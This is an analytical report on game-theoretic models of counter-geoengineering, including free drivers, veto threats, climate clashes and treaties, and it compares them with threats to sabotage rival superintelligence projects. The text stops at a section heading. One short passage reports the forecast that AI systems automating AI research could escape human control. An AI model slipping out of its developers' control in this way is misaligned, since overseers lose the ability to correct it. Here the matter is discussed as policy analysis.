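# Counter-Geoengineering Models and the Threat of Mutual Sabotage Between AI Projects

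## When one state's technology affects every other state

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, chiefly with reflective particles in the stratosphere. A state that did this on a large scale would also cool every other country, including those that objected. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) gave the first detailed analysis of how an objecting state might cancel the cooling by technical means, which they called counter-geoengineering. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival powers can already threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two subjects have little in common technically, but both raise the question of whether a state can stop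 a rival's project, whose effects it cannot escape, by threatening to undo or sabotage it.

### The free driver

Sulfur released in the stratosphere forms a fine mist that reflects sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines emitted 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1991, the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius within six months and stayed cooler for about two years, according to *International Governance of Climate Engineering* (Parson and Ernst, 2013). The paper also reports preliminary calculations in which five to ten grams of sulfur offset the heating effect of a ton of carbon dioxide. The particles fall out of the stratosphere after a few months to a few years, so a state that wanted lasting cooling would have to keep replacing them. Parson and Ernst call the technology "fast, cheap, and imperfect". It would not stop ocean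 acidification, and it could deplete ozone and shift regional weather.

Politically, the most important feature of solar geoengineering is its low cost. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive for the state that does it, but the benefits are global, so each state has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and it leaves the world with too little of something nearly everybody wants. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) argued that solar geoengineering has almost the opposite problem. He cited a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming. More recent estimates run to tens of billions, which a major economy could still afford. At that price, the state that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman called the free driver, can provide it, and every other state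 gets the same amount.

His model treats the cost as zero. Each of *n* nations has a preferred level of cooling, written *x* with the nation's number, and if no institution restrains them the level the world gets is

*y* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

Preferences in the middle of the range do not affect the result. Weitzman also assumed that too much cooling hurts a country more than too little, and he proposed, "somewhat arbitrarily," a ratio of three to one. A country then loses 0.75 points for each degree of cooling above what it wants and 0.25 points for each degree below.

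Take three countries of equal population, with preferences invented for illustration: A wants 0.2°C of cooling, B wants 0.5°C and C wants 1.0°C.

| Actual cooling | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 0.2°C | 0 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| 0.5°C | 0.225 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 1.0°C | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.975 |

C sends up its aircraft and the world cools by 1.0°C. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning no country can do better by changing only its own choice. C has exactly the cooling it wants, and A and B could only add more, which would hurt them further. Yet the total loss is about three and a half times what it would be at 0.2°C. The world would even do better with no geoengineering at all, though that depends on the numbers in this example. Weitzman notes that a free driver's choice might sometimes be better than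 doing nothing.

Weitzman's remedy was a vote in which increasing the cooling needs a three-quarters majority and decreasing it needs only a quarter of the votes. B and C together hold two-thirds of the votes here, so they could not push the level above 0.2°C, which is also where the total loss is smallest. Weitzman called the proposal naïve, since states rarely accept binding votes from an international body.

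The free-driver result depends heavily on A and B being unable to reverse the cooling. Weitzman observes that the model would have no defined outcome if other states could freely do so. He assumed they could not, reasoning that counter-geoengineering is difficult. The work that began in 2018 relaxes this assumption.

### Who could actually deploy

Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could cool the planet if nobody opposed it. He probably overestimated how many countries could do this. According to Parker and colleagues, Parson and Ernst argued that sustained deployment would require physical and technical capabilities that only the most advanced states have.

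In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a deployment that would cool the planet by 1°C by 2050. It would take one to ten million metric tons of sulfur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred specialized high-altitude aircraft, which do not exist today. They identify ten states whose aerospace industries could develop such aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

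A state would also have to withstand pressure from its opponents, which leaves only the United States and China. Horton and colleagues use India to show why. Its drug industry depends on Chinese ingredients, its armed forces depend on Russian equipment, and its digital infrastructure is exposed to cyberattack, so they think it almost certain that joint American and Chinese opposition would stop an Indian deployment. They think it is impossible to say in the abstract whether either superpower could stop the other.

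By contrast, Martin and Moore (2025) argue in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* that many states, and even non-state actors, could afford stratospheric injection. The disagreement is partly about what is being measured, since a state may have the money but lack the aircraft or the power to resist sanctions. But part of it is substantive. Horton and colleagues describe their own scenario as extreme and concede that any of the ten states could begin a smaller deployment, which might alarm the superpowers less. Their conclusion about two states therefore applies to large, rapid cooling against strong opposition, and it assumes that no third power catches up before mid-century.

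In that large case, at least, the free driver is likely to be a great power facing another great power, rather than a desperate small country acting alone, as previously imagined. The states involved are therefore much more like those in the AI proposal, whose leading example is an American project to build superintelligence while China watches.

*Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) argues that researchers should start from rivalry between states, and that a government might coerce others by deploying the technology or threatening to. If that is right, the resemblance is closer still, and a state's preferred temperature is a poor guide to what it will do. Weitzman's model does not account for a state that wants leverage and cares little about the climate.

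### Why states might fear a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would be in danger whether its rival's AI project went well or badly.

If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, the technology would speed up all later military invention, and some of the results could destroy the existing nuclear balance. For instance, sensors might locate submarines that now hide in the ocean, or a missile defense might leave the other side unable to strike back. A state that alone had such tools could dictate terms. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead too large for rivals to resist.

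A rival could also lose control of its AI. The main way this happens in the account by Hendrycks and colleagues is that AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, each generation designing the next. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think that with present safeguards a full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control. The danger would extend to other countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence between AI powers, likewise identifies two motives for a regime of mutual sabotage, the risks of advanced AI itself and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage.

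Both halves of this argument rest on forecasts about a technology that does not yet exist. But governments can act on such fears even if the forecasts are wrong. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about the incentives to race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that the supposed prize for winning can likewise motivate the people who decide whether to build, as long as they believe the claims about it.

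A state building superintelligence would clearly resemble the free driver in one respect, since its decision would settle a condition that every other state has to live under. But Weitzman's result requires a technology so cheap that cost can be ignored, and nobody describes frontier AI that way. His free driver also gets what it wants, whereas a state that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the victims. A state that believes in this danger therefore has a reason for caution even if no rival threatens it.

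### Deterrence and credible threats

Deterring a state means dissuading it from an act it would otherwise choose. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a bank vault does with theft. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that outweigh the gains, such as a prison sentence for a thief.

Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, relied on punishment. Each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. The retaliation would not have saved anybody in the country already hit. Removing another state's cooling particles, or corrupting its AI training run, belongs mainly under denial, because the target fails to get what it was paying for. (It may also be punished along the way, if it has spent a great deal of money or if the response does wider damage.)

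Any threat of this kind has to be credible. Parker and colleagues' general rule is that a state must gain more than it loses by carrying out its threat. This must hold after the threat has failed to deter, when the state decides whether to act on it. Bombing a great power's airfields would certainly interrupt its geoengineering, but it might also start a war between great powers, and the target may reasonably doubt that anyone would accept that risk for the sake of the climate. The target also has to know about the threat, so a state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps entirely secret.

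A small Cold War case closely resembles counter-geoengineering. In Project West Ford, the US military planned to release hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to form a belt that would reflect radio signals. A first attempt failed in 1961. In July 1962 the Soviet Union stated that it would destroy any second experiment by orbiting needles in the opposite direction. The United States launched anyway in May 1963, the experiment succeeded, and the Soviet government responded with a letter of complaint to the UN Secretary-General. Horton and colleagues infer from the launch that the United States "evidently" judged the threat non-credible. The stakes were fairly low, because the needles would have burned up on re-entry within a few years.

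Game theorists would draw this episode as a game tree, a diagram in which each fork is a decision and each endpoint is an outcome that the players rank from best to worst. At the first fork, the United States decides whether to launch. If it launches, the Soviet Union decides at the second fork whether to destroy the belt or leave it alone. Game theorists solve the tree by starting at the end, a method called backward induction. If the Soviet Union would rather leave the belt alone, the United States can foresee this and launch. If instead the Soviet Union would prefer to destroy the belt, and the United States would rather not launch than see its experiment wrecked, the United States does not launch. An observer would then see neither a launch nor a countermeasure, even though the threat of a countermeasure prevented the launch.

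This reasoning assumes that each side knows how the other ranks the outcomes and that the Soviet Union notices the launch while it can still respond. The tree also leaves out how quickly events happen, which matters a great deal in practice. Nuclear crises can force decisions within minutes, but Parker and colleagues point out that a contest over stratospheric particles could leave governments months or even years to negotiate before either side's actions strongly affected the climate.

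### What kind of comparison this is

A search found no publications that directly compare counter-geoengineering with the sabotage of AI projects. Some may exist, but the comparison has no established literature.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* comes closest to comparing AI with geoengineering. It compares the race to AGI with overfishing, emissions cuts and nuclear weapons. It treats overfishing and emissions as prisoner's dilemmas, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The post argues that accumulating damage makes cooperation more attractive over time in those two cases, but that nothing similar happens in the AGI race. This may be correct, but emissions are only the free-rider part of the climate problem, and the post does not discuss solar geoengineering.

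Writers in both fields have mostly compared their subject to nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposal on mutual assured destruction, while Parker and colleagues discuss nuclear deterrence largely to explain how counter-geoengineering would differ from it. Comparing the two fields directly means asking whether a threat to sabotage an AI project meets the conditions under which a threat to cancel cooling would deter. The four most important conditions are whether the rival can neutralize the project, whether it can detect the project in time, whether the response would escalate, and whether there is a settlement both sides prefer to conflict. The models and technical claims come from named authors, but any judgment that a condition carries over from geoengineering to AI is this report's inference, as is the comparison between Weitzman's free driver and a state that leads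 in AI.

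## The 2018 model in which a counter-measure acts as a veto

In Weitzman's model, the free driver gets the cooling it wants because nobody can undo it. Parker and colleagues asked what would happen if another state could. Their paper is short and contains no new data or climate modeling. It describes techniques that might counteract the cooling, sets out when a threat to use them would be credible, and analyzes the threat as a game with two moves.

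### Removing the particles or offsetting them

Neutralizing means removing the cooling particles from the stratosphere or disabling them. A state might spray a base to react with the acidic sulfur mist, although this would help only if the resulting salt reflected less sunlight or fell out of the air sooner. It might also release a substance that makes the particles stick together, grow heavier and sink faster. Parker and colleagues suggest the best place to do this could be right behind the aircraft releasing the particles, before the plume spreads out. They set aside the security problem of one state's aircraft having to keep following another's.

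Countervailing means leaving the particles where they are and adding something that warms the planet by the same amount. Greenhouse gases are the obvious candidates. Parker and colleagues also discuss tiny solid particles with a metal coating under ten nanometers thick, which would let sunlight through but trap outgoing heat, as coated windows do in cold climates. A warming agent can offset any kind of solar geoengineering, but a neutralizing agent has to suit the material the other state is using.

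Perfect neutralizing would return the climate to where it would have been without geoengineering. Countervailing might restore the average temperature, but sunlight would still be dimmer. *Counteracting the climate effects of volcanic eruptions using short-lived greenhouse gases* (Fuglestvedt, Samset and Shine, 2014) examined a plan to offset an eruption three times the size of Pinatubo. The climate scientist Peter Cox raised the same objection to the plan in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, pointing out that greenhouse gases would do nothing about the change in sunlight, which is how large eruptions mainly affect ecosystems.

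Parker and colleagues think neutralizing would also be less provocative than countervailing. It could mirror the original intervention exactly, while countervailing always introduces a new warming effect. It leaves less room for miscalculation, since nobody has to balance two different effects. A government may also see the undoing of its project as less hostile than an equal effect in the opposite direction. This is a hypothesis about how governments would react, and whether it holds probably depends on the technique. For example, a government might find foreign aircraft trailing its own just as hostile as countervailing.

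Shooting the aircraft down would also stop the cooling, but Parker and colleagues class the destruction of equipment as military action and exclude it from their definition of counter-geoengineering. An attack would risk war, and most governments would consider it out of proportion to the offense. Counter-geoengineering interests Parker and colleagues because it might offer an option between sanctions, which a determined great power can ignore, and force. Some might still class it with "gray zone" conflict, which covers hostile acts, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, that don't involve regular armed forces.

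A real government could still use force, even though the definition leaves it out. In *Contesting the Climate*, Bas and Mahajan (2020) put geoengineering, counter-geoengineering and military force into one model and found that under certain conditions countries may prefer military intervention to peaceful responses.

### What would make the threat credible

For a state to believe that a rival would really carry out counter-geoengineering, Parker and colleagues suggest, the technique must meet three conditions.

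The counter-measure's cost must be small compared with the damage the objecting state expects from the cooling, but it can exceed the cost of the cooling itself. As a hypothetical example, if a rival's $2 billion program would do a country $50 billion of harm, a $10 billion response is still worthwhile.

The side effects on health and the environment must be tolerable. Parker and colleagues think a technique that risked mass casualties would probably not be a credible deterrent.

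Finally, the agent must not stay in the atmosphere much longer than the one it counters. Sulfur hexafluoride is a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, so a modest quantity would have a large effect, but it lasts more than 3,000 years. If the deploying state gave in and grounded its aircraft, the cooling would fade within a few years and the warming would continue for millennia. Parker and colleagues compare this to a "doomsday device". A threat to use it is hard to believe because the warming would also harm the state making the threat.

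Parker and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how strict the lifetime condition is. They say the warming agent should last about as long as the cooling agent or less, but elsewhere they say a plausible warming agent should last about a decade instead of a century. One of their candidates, the gas difluoromethane, lasts five years and would outlive most sulfur particles. Engineered particles might fit the condition better, because a designer could adjust their lifetime somewhat independently of how much heat they trap.

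Nuclear politics poses a harder challenge to the conditions Parker and colleagues propose. Möller and Young observe that nuclear-armed states routinely threaten to use weapons that would be extremely harmful to themselves. If those threats deter anyone, a threat can work without tolerable side effects. But nuclear states usually make such threats to protect their survival, and few governments would see a cooler climate as a danger to theirs. The conditions therefore seem reasonable for most disputes about temperature.

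The deploying state's leaders must also know of the threat, but a private message would be enough if they believed it.

### Solving the game

The game has two players. State A expects to gain from solar geoengineering and state B expects to lose. Russia would fit the role of B in a scenario from SRM360's *SRM & Security* (2026), a primer written with the Center for Climate and Security. A coalition including the United States, Canada and China begins cooling the Arctic in the 2030s, and Russia objects to the return of the sea ice and to foreign forces in the region. The coalition could be A, since Parker and colleagues treat a small coalition like this one as a single state. The scenario does not include counter-geoengineering.

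A moves first and decides whether to cool. If it does, B decides whether to cancel the cooling. Parker and colleagues make three assumptions about what the players want:

- A prefers cooling that nobody cancels to no cooling.
- B prefers canceled cooling to cooling that nobody cancels.
- Both prefer no cooling to canceled cooling.

These are enough to put the outcomes in order for each player. In the table, 3 is the best outcome and 1 the worst.

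| Outcome | Rank for A | Rank for B |
|---|---|---|
| A cools and B does nothing | 3 | 1 |
| A does not cool | 2 | 3 |
| A cools and B cancels it | 1 | 2 |

If B cannot cancel the cooling, A cools, because cooling gives it 3 and not cooling gives it 2. This is the free-driver result. If B can cancel, backward induction starts with B's decision. Once A has cooled, B gets 1 by doing nothing and 2 by canceling, so it cancels. A can foresee this, so it compares the 1 it would now get from cooling with the 2 it gets from not cooling. It does not cool, and B never has to cancel.

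B's threat works in this game because B would want to carry it out. That depends on the second assumption, which does not hold for every opponent of solar geoengineering. According to a 2018 summary of the paper in Eos, a government might object because the new temperature would harm it, or because it fears that cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. A government with the second motive would look strange if it responded by releasing greenhouse gases. Parker and colleagues expect people who regard solar geoengineering as an unacceptable interference with nature to also oppose counter-geoengineering. Such opponents may have no credible threat, however strongly they object to the cooling.

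### When the players are less certain

The ranks are ordinal, so they give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. The order is enough when each side knows the other's preferences. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that real governments would not know them, and then the distances matter.

They do not calculate how much, but the extension is simple. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will cancel the cooling. Let *G* be what A gains if B does nothing and *L* what A loses if B cancels, both measured against not cooling at all. Cooling is worth the risk to A if

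(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose successful cooling is worth $90 billion to A, and a canceled attempt wastes $10 billion. A will go ahead unless it thinks B is at least 90% likely to respond. The low cost of solar geoengineering makes deterrence harder because a state loses little if the project fails. If the contest would also do $80 billion of other damage to A, its loss *L* rises to $90 billion and the threshold falls to 50%. A threat of wider harm can therefore deter A even if it is less believable than a threat only to spoil the project, though B may suffer some of that harm too.

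States would be uncertain mainly about each other's resolve. SRM360 expects that other states could easily detect a large deployment and could see the preparations well before it began. But new airbases don't show how much expense or danger a government will accept. Each side would have to judge that from what the other said and built. Parker and colleagues think this could lead to brinkmanship that continues after deployment starts, with one state adding more cooling and the other more warming, each hoping the other will give up. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz later modeled this kind of contest as a "climate clash" in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (2019).

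The trouble could start earlier, with research. Sikorsky (2025), in *A Dose of Realism*, applies two models from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the deterrence model, conflict happens because threats fail to restrain an aggressor, and in the spiral model, because each side misreads the other. Sikorsky thinks state-led research could set off such a spiral and even lead to a hasty deployment. The two models imply opposite policies for B. Developing a counter-measure may restrain a state that was going to deploy, but it may also alarm one that only wanted to do research.

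A bluff is possible as well. Suppose B would really rather put up with the cooling than pay to cancel it. The ranks are then:

| Outcome | Rank for A | Rank for B |
|---|---|---|
| A cools and B does nothing | 3 | 2 |
| A does not cool | 2 | 3 |
| A cools and B cancels it | 1 | 1 |

If A knows this, it cools the climate and B does nothing. If A does not know this, B can threaten to respond and hope that A backs down. The Soviet threat against Project West Ford may have been a bluff of this kind.

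B could do better by binding itself in advance to respond, for example by staking its government's reputation on a public promise or giving the decision to an agency with standing orders. If A learns of the commitment in time, it is back to choosing between 1 and 2 and does not cool. But if A commits itself to cooling first, B has to choose between 2 and 1 and does nothing. Whoever commits first wins, and if both commit before hearing from the other, both get their worst outcome. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

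Parker and colleagues say that A could preempt B's threat by committing first, but this works only if B is reluctant to respond. With the preferences in the first table, B would cancel the cooling anyway, and A would have committed itself to its own worst outcome.

### Who would hold the veto

Parker and colleagues conclude that any state that could credibly threaten counter-geoengineering would have an effective veto over solar geoengineering. They think this could be useful. A state that wanted to cool the planet would have to negotiate with every state able to stop it. Those states could withhold their consent until it made firm commitments to cut its emissions, or link their consent to matters unrelated to the climate.

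The bargaining would probably be less rigid than the word "veto" suggests. A government might tolerate a little cooling but oppose a lot, and it might drop its threat in return for a different deployment plan or a say in how the program was run. Both technologies are slow, so there would also be time to talk.

However, a single state could use the same power to block a deployment that nearly every other country wanted, or to extort concessions. The result could be too little cooling, rather than the excess that a free driver imposes. Weitzman's loss weights show how large the loss might be. Suppose there are ten countries of equal population, of which nine want 0.5°C of cooling and one wants none. At 0.5°C, the objector bears the entire loss of 0.375. If it vetoes the cooling, the other nine lose 0.125 each, for a total of 1.125, three times as much. Weitzman's voting rule would have let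 the nine go ahead.

The nine might also be desperate. Parker and colleagues note that countries may turn to solar geoengineering because they believe they face an environmental crisis, and could then see a threat to cancel it as highly aggressive. They also expect that only relatively powerful states could meet the technical demands of counter-geoengineering. Poor countries that feared for their rainfall would still have no veto, and would depend on a powerful state that shared their objection.

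### Whether anyone could do it

No state is known to have a counter-geoengineering capability. Parker and colleagues called counter-geoengineering a theoretical proposal that might never be developed, for technical and political reasons. They still thought it premature to dismiss it, since similar doubts had not prevented serious research on solar geoengineering.

In their earlier work on volcanoes, Fuglestvedt and his coauthors had an easier task than a state opposing solar geoengineering would, because the cooling from an eruption is temporary and the emissions would not have to continue for long. They still concluded that their plan faced significant challenges, and a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said the team had struggled to find a suitable short-lived gas.

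De Bolle and Kolemen (2024) are more optimistic in their preprint *Counter-Geoengineering*. They argue that a state could offset "moderate" solar geoengineering by releasing methane, the main component of natural gas. They estimate that 0.12 billion tons a year would be enough for about five years. That is about a quarter of Russia's annual gas production, so a large producer could do it without new technology.

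The preprint's arithmetic roughly holds up. One printed coefficient is ten times too large, but the next step uses the correct value. The preprint calls its figure for sulfur's cooling effect, 0.7 watts per square meter for each million tons, a high estimate, but it is in the middle of the range. With a high figure of 0.8, the requirement rises to 0.14 billion tons, or 29% of Russian production. The preprint also overstates how well the offset would last. Methane stays in the air for about 12 years on average, so part of each year's release is gone before the later releases arrive. If the cooling grew by the same amount every year, the methane would offset 80 to 85% of it in the fifth year, compared with about 90% in the preprint. By the tenth year, it would offset only about 70%.

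The bigger problem is that this would cancel very little cooling. By standard conversion factors, 0.12 billion tons of methane adds roughly 0.017 watts per square meter of warming. At the preprint's rate for sulfur, that offsets the cooling from about 25,000 tons of sulfur a year. The 1°C deployment that Horton and colleagues considered would use at least a million tons. Five years of methane releases would offset perhaps a twentieth of a degree of cooling, which seems unlikely to be worth a quarter of Russia's gas production every year. The proposal therefore probably fails the cost condition. It also fits badly with the lifetime condition, because the methane would remain in the air long after the sulfur had fallen out. At most, de Bolle and Kolemen show that an existing industry could produce a small offset, which falls short of a veto over a great power's program.

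Neutralizing the particles would avoid the leftover warming, but no one can yet test it at full scale. SRM360 reports that stratospheric injection has so far gone no further than a few small outdoor experiments, so there is no layer of particles to test on. A state that wanted to prevent the first deployment would have to make its threat before showing that the method worked.

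## The 2019 model of escalation, moratorium and joint deployment

In the game that Parker and colleagues analyzed, each state makes one yes-or-no decision, and B's ability to cancel the cooling is enough to stop A from starting. Real governments would also decide how much to cool or warm, and they could negotiate a treaty first. Heyen and colleagues included both choices in a two-country model that assumes counter-geoengineering exists and works. In this model, counter-geoengineering always gets rid of the free driver, but the countries can end up worse off than without it.

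### What each country gains and loses

Countries A and B each choose a temperature change, *gA* and *gB*, in degrees Celsius. Negative numbers mean cooling and positive numbers mean warming. The world gets the sum of the two:

*T* = *gA* + *gB*.

If A cools by 3°C and B warms by 1°C, the world ends up 2°C cooler. Each country also has a preferred change, *TA* or *TB*, and A wants more cooling than B. A's payoff is

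−(*b*/2)(*TA* − *T*)² − (*c*/2)*gA*²,

and B's has the same form. The first term is the harm from a temperature A doesn't want. Because the gap is squared, missing the preferred temperature by two degrees does four times as much harm as missing it by one. The second term is what A spends on its own intervention, and this also rises with the square. Both countries live with the temperature, but each pays only for what it does itself. All payoffs are zero or negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

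Unlike Weitzman's model, this one gives cooling a cost. The results depend on how that cost compares with the harm from the wrong temperature, a ratio Heyen and colleagues write as θ = *b*/*c*. The average of the two preferred changes is *T̄*, which they assume is negative, meaning the world is too warm on average. Δ measures disagreement and is half the distance between the two preferences, so A wants *T̄* − Δ and B wants *T̄* + Δ. If Δ is large enough, B wants a warmer world than the current one.

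### Why the free driver disappears

Suppose A knows what B will do. A should keep cooling until a little more would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when

*b*(*TA* − *gA* − *gB*) = *c* × *gA*.

Rearranging gives A's best response to B:

*gA* = θ/(θ + 1) × (*TA* − *gB*).

B's best response is the same with the letters swapped. If θ is 2, each country closes two-thirds of the gap between the temperature it wants and the temperature it would get by doing nothing.

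In equilibrium both countries are making their best response at once. Solving the two equations together gives

*gA* = θ*T̄*/(2θ + 1) − θΔ and *gB* = θ*T̄*/(2θ + 1) + θΔ.

Since *T̄* is negative, B cools when Δ is small and warms when Δ is large. The switch comes at

Δ = −*T̄*/(2θ + 1).

Below this threshold, both countries cool the world, and each leaves some of the work to the other. This is ordinary free riding, and counter-geoengineering makes no difference because neither wants to use it. Above the threshold, only A cools the world, and by more than B wants. If B has no means of warming, it does nothing and A is a free driver.

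If B can warm the climate, doing nothing is no longer its best choice. The cost of warming rises with the square of the amount, so the first hundredth of a degree costs B almost nothing and less than B gains from it. B's warming gives A more reason to cool, which gives B more reason to warm. The result is a climate clash, and the two countries stop only because each further degree costs more than the last.

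This argument depends on the smooth cost curve. A real program would need aircraft or factories before it produced any warming, and a government might tolerate a small excess of cooling to avoid paying for them. With a large fixed cost, the free-driver outcome could persist when countries disagree only mildly.

For example, let *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *T̄* = −2 and Δ = 2.5. The ratio *b*/*c* and the average preference *T̄* are the ones Heyen and colleagues use in their diagrams. A wants 4.5°C of cooling and B wants 0.5°C of warming, and Δ is far above the threshold of 0.4.

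Without a counter-measure, A cools by two-thirds of 4.5°C, which is 3°C. Its payoff is −(1.5)² − ½(3)² = −6.75. B spends nothing but is 3.5°C away from what it wants, so its payoff is −12.25.

If B can warm the climate and A keeps its cooling at 3°C, B would warm by about 2.3°C and improve its payoff to −4.08. But A would then raise its cooling to about 4.6°C, B would raise its warming to about 3.4°C, and so on until A cooled by 5.8°C and B warmed by 4.2°C. In the model, A and B choose once and at the same time, so these steps are only a way to find the outcome. The world ends up 1.6°C cooler, and A's payoff falls to −25.23 and B's to −13.23.

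B is now slightly worse off than when it had no counter-measure. B cannot fix this by stopping its counter-measure alone, because its payoff would be −39.69 with A still cooling by 5.8°C. Heyen and colleagues prove that, without a treaty, making counter-geoengineering available always lowers both A's payoff and the combined payoff. B's payoff also falls if θ is above about 1.6.

Most of the loss is wasted effort. Adding the two equilibrium equations cancels the Δ terms and leaves *T* = 2θ*T̄*/(2θ + 1), so the final temperature doesn't depend on how strongly the countries disagree. If they disagree more, they only spend more to reach the same temperature. In the example, spending accounts for two-thirds of the combined loss.

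### Two ways to avoid a clash

The two countries can sign one of two treaties before either acts. Under a moratorium treaty, neither country cools or warms the climate. Under a deployment treaty, they jointly cool it by the amount that maximizes their combined payoff. Splitting the cooling equally is cheapest because each country's costs rise with the square of its contribution, so each contributes 2θ*T̄*/(4θ + 1). In the example, each cools by 0.89°C, for a total of 1.78°C. The resulting temperature is close to that in the clash, at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

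A country signs only if it prefers the treaty to what would happen otherwise. If both countries prefer it, the treaty is stable.

| Outcome | Temperature change | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driver | −3.0°C | −6.75 | −12.25 | −19.00 |
| Climate clash | −1.6°C | −25.23 | −13.23 | −38.46 |
| Deployment treaty | −1.78°C | −7.81 | −5.58 | −13.39 |
| Moratorium treaty | 0 | −20.25 | −0.25 | −20.50 |

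Without counter-geoengineering, B would sign either treaty, but A would refuse both because it can get a payoff of −6.75 by acting alone. The deployment treaty would lower A's payoff by only about one point and raise B's by almost seven, but A has no reason to accept the loss.

With counter-geoengineering, the countries clash if they don't sign a treaty, and both prefer either treaty to a clash. A wants joint deployment, while B wants the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that such disagreements end in the moratorium, because non-intervention is the status quo and people may regard harm from acting as worse than harm from failing to act. The predicted outcome is therefore the moratorium, with a combined payoff of −20.5. The threat of a clash restrains A, but the two countries together are slightly worse off than they would be with a free driver.

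The result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. A common alternative, John Nash's bargaining solution, multiplies the two sides' gains over no agreement and picks the agreement with the largest product. By that measure the deployment treaty scores 133 and the moratorium 65. If the countries bargained this way and had only these two treaties to choose from, counter-geoengineering would lead to the best outcome in the table. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that they would judge counter-geoengineering much more favorably if joint deployment always won when both treaties were stable.

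Their formulas also show how the outcome changes as disagreement grows. With *b*, *c* and *T̄* as before, the results are:

| Disagreement (Δ) | Without counter-geoengineering | With counter-geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4°C | Both cool | Both cool |
| 0.4 to 0.96°C | Free driver | Climate clash |
| 0.96 to 1.0°C | Free driver | Deployment treaty |
| 1.0 to 1.79°C | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty |
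| 1.79 to 2.0°C | Deployment treaty | Moratorium treaty |
| Above 2.0°C | Free driver | Moratorium treaty |

(Countries that agree almost perfectly, with Δ below about 0.02°C, would also sign a deployment treaty.)

The clash happens when the countries disagree only mildly. In this range A does most of the spending, and the final temperature is close to what B wants. B would have to do much more of the cooling under a deployment treaty, so it prefers a small clash. When the countries disagree more strongly, the clash becomes too expensive for B as well, and it is willing to sign the treaty.

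### What the model gives in dollars

Heyen and colleagues based *b* on a 2015 estimate by the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues, in which economic growth is highest at a local average temperature of about 13°C and falls with the square of the distance from it. They applied this to two economies the size of the United States in 2015 and got *b* = $17.95 billion per square degree. They derived *c* = $8.35 billion from published estimates of the cost of spreading sulfur. A country therefore loses about $9 billion a year if the temperature is one degree from its preferred temperature, and pays about $4 billion a year to cool the world by one degree. They set *T̄* at −2.1°C.

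With these numbers, the clash occurs when Δ is between about 0.4 and 0.94°C. The countries sign the deployment treaty when Δ is between about 0.94 and 1.8°C, and above 1.8°C the tie-breaking rule gives the moratorium. But the moratorium has a better combined payoff than a free driver only when Δ is above about 2.9°C, so when Δ is just above 2°C, counter-geoengineering replaces the bad outcome of a free driver with a moratorium that is worse.

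Nobody has measured Δ for real governments, so Heyen and colleagues leave it open and illustrate it with two countries. One averaged 16°C before industrialization and the other 10°C, and both have since warmed by 3°C. If both want 13°C, the first wants 6°C of cooling and the second wants none, so Δ is 3°C and *T̄* is −3°C.

In the calibrated model, these two countries together lose about $253 billion a year with a free driver, $527 billion in a clash, $178 billion under joint deployment and $323 billion under a moratorium. The tie-breaking rule again selects the moratorium, so the existence of counter-geoengineering costs them about $70 billion a year. A modest change in what the governments want would remove this entire loss. If each country instead wanted the midpoint between 13°C and its own preindustrial temperature, Δ would be 1.5°C and they would sign the deployment treaty with or without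 a counter-measure.

The ratio of benefits to costs is also uncertain. In slides from March 2018, Heyen and colleagues set *b* ten times higher and *c* somewhat higher, which made θ about 13 instead of 2. At that earlier ratio, the clash would occur only when Δ was between about 0.08 and 0.16°C. At a tenth of the published ratio, it would occur from about 1.5°C to 4.7°C.

The published ratio could be too high or too low. Recent, higher cost estimates for solar geoengineering would lower it. But the calculation of *b* counts only one year of lost output. If an economy never made up the growth it lost, the harm would accumulate, and the ratio should be higher. In this model, cheap and highly valuable cooling makes a clash less likely because the clash would be so destructive that both sides would sign an agreement to avoid it.

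Heyen and colleagues found that, across the values they tried, A usually loses from counter-geoengineering and B usually gains. The combined effect is positive when counter-geoengineering replaces a free driver with joint deployment, or an extreme free driver with a moratorium. The combined effect is negative when it replaces a moderate free driver with a moratorium, or when no treaty is attractive and the countries clash. Occasionally, counter-geoengineering also prevents a deployment treaty that the countries would otherwise have signed.

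### When canceling costs more than cooling

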